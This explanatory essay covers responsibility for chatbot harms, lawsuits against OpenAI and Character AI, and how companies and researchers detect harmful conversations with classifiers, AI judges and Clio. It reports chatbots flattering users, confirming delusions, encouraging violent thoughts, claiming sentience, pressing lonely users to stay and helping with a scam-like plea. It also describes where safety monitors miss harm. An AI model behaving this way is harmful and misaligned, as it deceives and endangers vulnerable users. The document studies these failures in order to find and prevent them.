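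Chatbots fit parts of this argument well. Nobody can foresee exactly what a model will write to a particular user, since its makers can't read its knowledge directly and the program usually picks each word partly at random. Nor could anyone check every reply before the user sees it. But most chatbots do not rewrite themselves in use as Matthias's lift does. The underlying model generally stays fixed until the provider replaces it, so when its behaviour changes between versions, the provider has made the change.

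The claim that society can't do without the machine is even weaker. Matthias was thinking of tasks such as planetary exploration, for which he saw no simpler alternative. But a provider can keep its chatbot and remove one dangerous function, or send questions about medicines to an ordinary database.

The main dispute is over what a provider needs to control. In a footnote, Matthias rejects the reply that a maker can predict a machine's behaviour statistically. He argues that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift won't fail, so the figure is useless for assigning responsibility. That seems right about a single failure. But a provider also decides whether to offer a system that fails at a certain rate, and the rate is the most relevant fact for that decision. Before OpenAI released one of its models, for example, Williams and colleagues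 forecast how many bad replies it would give per 100,000.

Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers, but calls that "a different point". For chatbots, it may be the main point. A lift manufacturer sells the lift and leaves, while a chatbot provider usually runs the model on its own servers and could stop at any time. A drunk driver may have little control of the car when it crashes, but we blame him because he chose to drive. A chatbot provider has similar control over the risk because it chooses to release the chatbot and then to keep running it.

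Control over a risk is not enough for blame, however. Car makers know that people will die in their cars, but we blame them only if the risk was unreasonable, or if they ignored a defect they knew about or should have found. If a chatbot harms someone in a way that nobody had reason to expect, there may be no one to blame for the first case. Once the provider learns of the problem, or would have learned of it by taking reasonable care, it can be blamed for later cases. Ongoing review therefore affects who is to blame as well as what people know.

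### Could the model itself take the blame?

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues against blaming a chatbot when no person seems to be at fault. People can judge a model's output by moral standards, as when they call a reply cruel, but the paper concludes that it is inappropriate to hold the model morally responsible or to treat it as the bearer of a moral judgement.

*Beyond Personhood* (2024) adds practical objections to holding the model itself responsible. A model could at most be responsible for particular pieces of text, which leaves out wider patterns of harm. For example, a chatbot might recommend slightly lower salaries to women than to men across a million conversations, none of which looks alarming alone. It is also unclear how anyone could hold a model responsible, because a penalty is supposed to shape the offender's future behaviour. Engineers can retrain the model, but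 somebody must first decide how it ought to behave, and even a model that behaves as well as possible may still do harm.

Every remedy for a chatbot's mistake is something that people have to choose and carry out.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Even when people are at fault, it can be hard to say which ones. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, Helen Nissenbaum (1996) called this the problem of many hands, a phrase she took from writing about government. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed to the accidents, and no single contribution fully explained them. She also worried that people treat bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and sell software while disclaiming liability for it.

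*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) finds the same problem in chatbots that people use as counsellors. Research teams, product designers, service providers, platform owners, regulators and users all play a part, but none of them controls a specific reply, so each can cite the system's complexity to reduce its share of the blame. This makes blame hard to assign, but several parties may still deserve some, and each failure, such as a skipped check, should be investigated.

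People may also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest person absorbs the blame, despite having had little control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the 2009 crash of Air France 447, after which much of the criticism fell on pilots who had suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

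The person closest to what a chatbot says is often the user. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes helps people who can check the answer, but many people ask because they can't check it themselves.

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) propose a different imbalance in *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry*. Someone who gets a model to write a good essay with little effort deserves little credit, because credit usually depends on skill or effort. If the essay is defamatory, the same person may deserve full blame for publishing it, since carelessness is enough for blame. The argument works well for people who use a model to produce something for others, but it does not apply to a patient who merely reads a chatbot's answer and believes it.

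### A wrong dose from a pharmacy's app

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers an app, built on another company's model, that answers customers' questions about their medicines. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis has just been prescribed methotrexate, which patients with her condition take once a week. She has moved the tablets to a pill organiser and thrown away the box, so she asks the app how often to take them. It answers "once a day". She follows this advice and ends up in hospital.

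The table sets out what each party ought to do, which is forward-looking responsibility.

| Party | Before any report | After a report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Test the model on likely medical uses, tell deployers about its weaknesses and give them a way to report errors | Investigate, warn other deployers who face the same risk, and correct the model |
| Pharmacy | Take doses from verified records and have pharmacists check samples of the answers | Switch off dosing answers, trace customers who may have received wrong ones, and tell the provider |
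| User | Follow the label, and ask a pharmacist if it conflicts with the app | Stop relying on the app, if she knows about the fault |

If nobody had reported such an error before, most of the blame for the woman's injury belongs to the pharmacy. It knew what she had been prescribed, employed people who could have checked the answer, and invited her to rely on the app. Matthias excused the makers of a cancer-detection system partly because it was meant for places without a specialist, and that reason doesn't apply to a pharmacy.

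The provider's share of the blame depends on what it knew and what it told its customers. It deserves considerable blame if it advertised the model for medical advice without testing it on doses, and much less if it clearly warned customers against that use. The woman was perhaps unwise to throw away the box, but she asked a source that her pharmacy had given her. Her share would be larger if she were a nurse who knew the drug.

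Now suppose she reports the error and the pharmacy does nothing. Three weeks later, a man receives the same answer and follows it. The pharmacy is now much more to blame, because it knew of the danger and could have switched off the answers within a day. If it passed the report to the provider and the provider also did nothing, the provider is also more to blame. If the pharmacy didn't pass the report on, the provider may still be at fault for having no good way to learn of such errors. The man is no more to blame than the woman was, because nobody warned him about the error.

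The provider's failure doesn't excuse the pharmacy, because one company's blame doesn't reduce the other's. A court might still split the compensation between them, and their contract might then move the cost from one to the other.

Some faults go unrepaired because nobody can reproduce them. If the app gives the wrong answer once in 200 attempts, a pharmacist who repeats the question ten times has only about a 5% chance of seeing the error, and would need roughly 600 attempts to have a 95% chance. Closing the complaint after ten correct answers would therefore be a mistake, even if the check looked diligent.

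A lawsuit filed in October 2026 makes similar allegations in a case with no separate deployer between the developer and the user. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They say she reduced her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero before her death. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

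### What courts have decided so far

The clearest ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a small sum. A tribunal in British Columbia heard that Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after travelling, but its answer linked to another page on the website that said he couldn't.

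Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member rejected this argument, remarking that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The member found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect Moffatt to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Its reasoning fits the pharmacy well, although a small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

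In a much graver case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued in a federal court in Florida in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the companion service Character AI. She alleged that the service's design had contributed to his death. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution, and allowed product liability claims that concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

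If a chatbot counts as a product, a well-developed body of product liability law applies to it (George Mason University, 2026). Under strict product liability, a claimant generally has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The *Garcia* ruling decided no questions of fact. In January 2026 the parties disclosed that they had agreed to settle, without publishing the terms, so no court decided whether the app had contributed to the boy's death.

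#### Raine and the coordinated cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The parents allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it the same way for conversations about self-harm.

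OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. It argued that the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, since its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and anyone from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

The defence has some force, because a provider has less control over someone who deliberately evades its protections. But a company can often foresee misuse. If it knows that teenagers use the chatbot without permission, or that a simple excuse gets past a safeguard, a rule in its terms of service is a weak precaution. Blaming a distressed teenager for breaking the rule could also make him the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

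No court has yet decided between these accounts. In February 2026 a judge put *Raine* and eleven other cases under common management, although the Raine family objected, and paused them until a new judge took over. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the arrangement. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team to lead the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

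By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits. Fifteen months after the Raines sued, the two sides still disagreed about which legal standard should apply. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the families argue ChatGPT is a product, while OpenAI argues it is a service.

#### Harm to other people

Some plaintiffs never used the chatbot. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a separate federal case over the same killing in favour of the state case. According to the Daily Journal, he observed that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and that the risk of users harming others may differ from the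 risk of users harming themselves. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable.

What the company knew is also central to two cases about mass shootings. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. By contrast, seven families affected by a school shooting in Canada allege that OpenAI decided not to tell the police about the attacker's violent conversations, Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*. If that is true, the company can't claim ignorance in the Canadian case, though this doesn't settle whether it had a duty to report the conversations.

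#### The states' cases

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The ten-count consumer-protection suit seeks to make Altman personally liable (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*, 2026). OpenAI wanted a federal court to hear the case, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Later that month, Florida requested a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026).

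On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI that share lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse the company of using sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent.

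The states' claims remain allegations. As of mid-October, Bernard and Hendrix expected nine state courts to consider many of the same allegations in parallel. A state suing over misleading safety claims may have an easier task than a bereaved family, because it can focus on what the company told the public rather than on what caused a particular death.

### Do lawsuits work as a form of review?

Lawsuits are one of the few processes that can force a company to explain itself to someone with power over it. Courts can order the company to hand over internal documents, such as any that record testers' doubts before the April 2025 GPT-4o update. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that even companies that eventually win may face extensive demands for information about design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments.

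A suit may also prompt changes before any ruling. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the suit led to the improvements. Courts can act within days in an emergency. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. About a week later a judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order applied only to that account, which OpenAI had already suspended.

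Chatbots change much faster than courts decide cases about their design. OpenAI has replaced the model that Adam Raine used, so a verdict on it would come too late to protect that model's users, although it could still set a standard for later models. Lawsuits are also a poor way to discover harms, because they require an identifiable victim, evidence of what the chatbot wrote and usually a serious injury. A job applicant who loses an offer because a chatbot invented a conviction may never learn why.

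Confidential settlements limit what reviewers at other companies can learn, because they leave no court findings to study. Garcia's family had every right to settle, and a trial might have been painful and uncertain. A settlement is not an admission of fault. Chambers points out that companies may settle because verdicts are unpredictable rather than because they expect to lose.

Making liability depend on what a company knew also risks rewarding companies that avoid looking for harm. A careful search creates a record that plaintiffs can use, and a company that never searched may be able to plead ignorance. Negligence law reduces this advantage because courts also consider what a careful company would have discovered. Strict liability, which Nissenbaum favoured for software, reduces it further because the company may have to pay whether or not it looked.

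## How do reviewers find harm in live conversations?

A company looking for harm has to find a few damaging conversations among millions of ordinary ones, and the damaging ones may look much like the rest. Reviewers can wait for users to report harm, run automatic classifiers on messages, have AI judges read whole conversations, or study public complaints. Each method relies on somebody's standard of harm, whether the user's, a clinician's, an outside researcher's or the company's own.

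### Reports from users and their families

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them, collected accounts through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Clinicians working in pairs judged that 102 accounts described delusional beliefs. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the beliefs. More than half of the 185 accounts mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, one in six mentioned a lost job, and four described a suicide.

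Software that reads conversations would miss much of this harm, because people lose jobs and partners outside the chat. But the people in most trouble may be the least likely to report it. Accounts from relatives and friends were 38 percentage points more likely than first-hand ones to describe a loss of insight, meaning the person could no longer recognise that something was wrong. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of a delusion may not see it as one, although relatives may also tend to report the more severe cases.

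Under this method, the user or a relative decides that harm has occurred, and the clinicians decide what kind. The clinicians agreed only moderately about who was delusional, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Nobody verified the accounts, and people chose whether to send them, so reviewers can use them to spot a problem but not to determine how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it.

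Reviewers learn more when users share their actual conversations. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, some of them through the same support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many for the team to read closely, so a language model labelled each message using 28 codes the team had developed. The model's agreement with the human coders (0.57) was close to the coders' agreement with one another (0.61).

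In the chat logs of 19 people, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The logs record what the chatbot wrote, which a relative's account usually can't. However, the team designed its codes to describe these 19 people, not to distinguish delusional conversations from ordinary ones, so the 80% figure doesn't show how unusual such sycophancy is.

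### Automatic classifiers

A classifier is a program that scores a message or conversation for one kind of content, such as suicidal intent, and flags it if the score is high enough. It can check far more text than people could read, and it doesn't depend on anyone reporting a problem.

Company-wide estimates need this kind of automation. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal intent and 0.07% had conversations with signs of psychosis or mania (The Star, 2025). At the 900 million weekly users that Morrin and colleagues cite, that would be about 1.35 million and 630,000 people a week. The figures do not measure whether ChatGPT made these people's distress better or worse.

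The company that makes a model usually sets the standard for judging its replies. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped the company teach the model to recognise distress and respond with care. OpenAI measured progress by how often replies fell short of "our desired behavior". Clinical advice makes that standard more credible, but OpenAI still chose the standard and graded its own work against it.

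Classifiers also miss harmful content and flag harmless content. OpenAI has acknowledged that some content got past its blocks, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic found a wider range of errors when it checked its own classifiers with a tool, also called Clio, that groups conversations by subject. The researchers had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups in which its ratings disagreed with the classifiers' results.

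The classifiers wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in one group of role-plays with "sensitive themes". The check treated Claude's ratings as correct, so it showed only where two automatic systems disagreed, and people still had to work out which was right.

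Even a good classifier produces many false positives when the harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it will catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and produce 9,990 false positives. Its recall, the share of harmful conversations it catches, is 90%, but its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only about 8%.

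Like benchmarks, classifiers find only what somebody thought to look for. They may also cover too little of the conversation. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

### AI judges that follow the user's mood

OpenAI has tried to find problems that nobody has listed in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method based on the idea that people react when a chatbot fails them, sometimes without realising it. For example, a user might keep asking for advice while sounding more discouraged with each message.

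Reviewers use language models as judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for harm. The conversations come from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A judge looks for signs that the user's mood has worsened, then considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused the change. It writes a diagnosis that quotes the evidence and describes the apparent effect on the user. AI models then group the diagnoses and summarise what they have in common, so a fault that recurs in many conversations appears as a single pattern. Because the judges read only past conversations, they cannot help a user while a conversation is going wrong.

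Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Mood is therefore a useful but weak guide to where reviewers should look. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, but if 1% of other conversations contained a violation, only about 2% of those with a worsening mood would. Sheahan also stresses that OpenAI does not use the user's mood as a training target. This matters because a model trained to keep people cheerful could easily become more sycophantic.

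In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro (a small program) to delete certain data, but didn't specify whether to delete individual cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking first or suggesting a backup, and the user replied that all their data had gone. A reviewer who saw only the code might have missed the mistake, which became clear from the user's reply. The judge attributed it to ChatGPT's failure to ask what the user meant.

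Another user wanted to make a girl cry. ChatGPT repeatedly helped by suggesting increasingly aggressive tactics, though it sometimes also encouraged respect. The user came to tie their own worth to getting a reply from her and grew anxious, and the judge noticed the conversation because of that anxiety. ChatGPT broke the rule against negativity towards individuals, which exists to protect people like the girl, but the search would probably have missed the conversation if the user had stayed calm. In a similar case, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", ChatGPT polished a plea for a gift card that looked like a romance scam.

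#### How good are the judges?

OpenAI tested the judges on real conversations and conversations written by red teams. Human experts rated how serious the problems were, and the judges scored each problem they found from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe). GPT-5's scores were closest to the experts', followed by those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and then the still older o1. The models ranked in the same order on F1, which combines precision and recall. Most of the improvement came from finding more of the real problems. Letting a judge reason for longer also helped, but less than using a better model.

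Sheahan concludes that o1, then only about a year old, was not capable enough for this kind of auditing. If so, a company that searched with o1 and found little harm would have had little evidence that harm was rare. The test set contained an unusually high share of problems, so even GPT-5's score doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise in ordinary traffic. GPT-5 had also written some of the replies it was judging, and a judge might miss the same problems as the model it assesses.

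As a further check, OpenAI compared the judges' findings with what it already knew about its models. Without being told what to look for, the judges found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, which matched public feedback and the company's own notes. This is good evidence that the judges can detect widespread differences between models, but weaker evidence that they can find a rare, previously unknown harm.

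The Model Spec remains the main standard, but reviewers can find gaps in it by starting from users' reactions. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking permission to continue instead of doing the next step. That was only a borderline breach of the rules, but the user was annoyed enough to ask ChatGPT to stop.

### A user who is pleased while being harmed

Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems that the users apparently hadn't noticed. But the search reached those conversations because the user's mood had worsened for some reason. If a chatbot tells a man that his colleagues are spying on him and he feels relieved that somebody finally believes him, his mood may not worsen, and the search may miss the conversation.

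Reani and Tian (2026), in *LCAM*, give a general reason to expect such cases. A reply, such as sycophantic agreement, can satisfy what a user wants now while weakening their ability to think and decide for themselves. Their framework is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. Anthropic has used Clio to measure this for its own chatbot.

#### Clio

Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to study how people used Claude without reading their conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few users or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio sorted 94% into the right categories. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

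Grouping conversations can reveal abuse that no single conversation shows. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual request broke the rules, but Anthropic concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. However, a tool that looks for common patterns will miss an isolated disastrous conversation, and Clio cannot show what people do after a conversation ends.

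Clio's privacy protections also have limits. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Even with every protection on, Tamkin and colleagues offer test results rather than a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from Clio's summaries.

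#### The disempowerment study

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A single conversation rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

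A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on their potential for three kinds of harm. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though this is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale. The table gives the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the study.

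| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the chatbot to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the riskiest. About 8% had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

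The study also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, sometimes acting on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, the user had taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

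To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

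This is fairly direct evidence of the weakness of searching by mood. Such a search could find someone who regrets sending a message but would tend to miss someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy and is grateful for the help. But a rating is not quite the same as a mood, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so nobody knows whether the same users would have liked a more challenging reply just as much.

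High ratings would be more worrying if companies trained their models to earn them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing its highest-scoring replies barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The scores therefore did not reflect users' apparent liking for such answers, but they gave little protection against them.

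#### Whose values?

The study's definition refers to the user's own values, but Anthropic wrote the rating instructions and its model applied them. This matters in conversations about relationships, where Claude sometimes called a user's partner "abusive" and told the user to leave. The study treats this as a potential distortion of the user's judgement, but someone who really is being abused might find it very useful. Neither Claude nor the rating model has the partner's account, but a reviewer who penalised every firm judgement could push the chatbot towards unhelpfully neutral answers.

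The instructions for finding users who treated Claude as an authority also wrongly picked out users who made Claude call them "Master". Mistakes like this are hard to catch if nobody can read the conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups each study about 250,000 conversations with Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some that worked well there failed on Claude's traffic because people used Claude differently from the chatbot in WildChat.

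### Searching from outside the company

#### Risk factors in the replies

Reviewers can avoid depending on the user's mood by examining only what the chatbot writes. The eight risk factors that Akpinar and colleagues chose include "attachment reinforcement", in which a chatbot asks the user to stay because it would be lonely. A detector can flag this whether the user finds it touching or disturbing. The detector needs only the chatbot's replies, so an outside researcher with a collection of conversations could use it without the provider's help.

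The team generated 47,062 replies by giving three language models prompts designed to bring out the eight behaviours. An AI judge checked each reply for each behaviour three times and took the majority verdict. These labels matched a human annotator's 92% of the time, but there was only one annotator.

The researchers then used the labels to train a simple classifier that takes little compute. In their best system, this classifier flags suspicious replies and a language model checks only those. On replies labelled by the human annotator, the system had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76, averaged across the behaviours, so it missed about a quarter of cases. It was about as accurate as having the language model check every reply, with 73% fewer checks. On a sample of 10,066 WildChat replies, where the behaviours were much rarer, it needed 97% fewer checks.

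The researchers also tried the system on conversations from the people whom Moore and colleagues had studied. It flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies in those conversations, compared with 1.5% in WildChat. The WildChat figure is puzzling because the combined system was supposed to flag a reply only if the language model also flagged it, yet the language model flagged only 0.4% on its own. The difference between the two sets of conversations is large with either WildChat figure.

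The flags also came in clusters. If a chatbot had just tried to reinforce a user's attachment, it was about seven times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply. A reviewer could therefore pay more attention to repeated flags than to isolated ones.

The detectors had trouble with fiction. In excerpts from Replika conversations, the language model working alone flagged more than a quarter of replies for claiming a physical body. Most of the flagged replies contained stage directions, such as a role-play character might use to describe a hug. The team had left role-play out of its training material, and it is unclear whether the model misclassified fiction or detected something that might affect a lonely user.

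Nobody has yet shown that these flags predict harm. Akpinar and colleagues chose the behaviours because each could plausibly lead to psychological harm, and they say that testing the connection would require following users over time. Until somebody does that, reviewers can use the detectors to find that a chatbot often asks people not to leave, but not to determine whether this harms them.

#### Complaints in public

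Outsiders without access to conversations can study what people post about chatbots. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) identified five concerns in Reddit discussions. Some are familiar, such as delusion and addiction, but another is that ChatGPT blames users for its own limitations, which a company might not think to look for.

The 575,000 posts in *Move Fast and Mend Things* came from a much larger search of the same kind, in which a language model filtered 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities. The model then extracted the main ideas from the posts it kept, merged similar ones, and sorted the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers deliberately gave it no existing list of harms.

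When the researchers checked 50 of the 575,000 posts that the model had kept, only 70% were about harm from AI. They report a recall of 0.97, but calculated it from a sample with equal numbers of kept and rejected posts, whereas the model rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. Their figures imply that about one in 50 rejected posts was about harm from AI. Across some five million rejected posts, that would be around 100,000 missed cases, and the true recall would be nearer 80%. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single wrongly rejected post.

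With this method, the researchers did find problems that experts had overlooked. Of the 24 categories in a list of AI risks compiled at MIT, their own categories fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. But the MIT list had no entry for grief over the loss of an AI companion. Posts about this grief jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The increases were visible within days, much sooner than they would usually appear in formal incident databases.

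Public posts can also describe harm that a provider would not recognize from its logs. Some people complained that medical professionals had entered their personal information into AI tools without consent. To the provider, those conversations might look like ordinary requests from satisfied customers.

Here the person posting decides what counts as harm, so many posts report ordinary irritation. The model labelled 45% of the posts as user frustration, often alongside another harm, and 14% as psychological distress. Some posts show real distress but describe a fear rather than an event. One person who had confided intrusive thoughts to a chatbot was terrified that the chats would leak, even after deleting them.

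Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the method will underrepresent harm to other groups. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the person who wrote them, and third parties who never learn of a conversation cannot post about it.

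## How can reviewers tell whether a harm is growing?

The number of reports of a harm depends on how much people use the chatbot, how often that use causes harm, and what share of cases people report. If reports double in a year, the chatbot may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or victims may have become more willing to complain.

Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations about medicines in one year and harms the user in one of every 1,000. If one in ten harmed users reports it, there will be 100 reports. The next year it holds four million such conversations and harms the user in one of every 2,000. If one in ten still reports it, there will be 200 reports, even though each conversation has become half as risky.

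How willing people are to report harm can matter just as much. US surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that share doubled, complaints would double even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

### What news-based records contain

A non-profit organisation runs the AI Incident Database. Volunteers submit mostly news articles, and editors combine reports of the same event into one numbered incident. Incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. The database depends heavily on what a few people happen to read. Earlier that year, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

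*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database gained 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, and Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 lists 148, over a third more. Atherton, one of the database's editors, warns against reading clusters of entries as a measure of how often harm occurs. Many of the new entries came from Kosovo, because manipulated election videos had prompted Atherton to work backwards through the local press. Eleven of the 148 concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks, and at least eight of those events had happened in 2024 or 2025.

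The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger and more automated monitor. The monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then label each event as an incident, a hazard that could plausibly lead to one, or neither.

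In November 2026, the OECD's incident monitor, *AIM*, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Recent entries included a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and a report of Microsoft lobbying against a trade ban, with the note "No actual harm reported". The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it may count a follow-up story a month later as a second event.

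The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that doesn't show that AI is getting safer. The share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' profits. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* has the same limitation. It sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and privacy, and tracks how media attention shifts between them.

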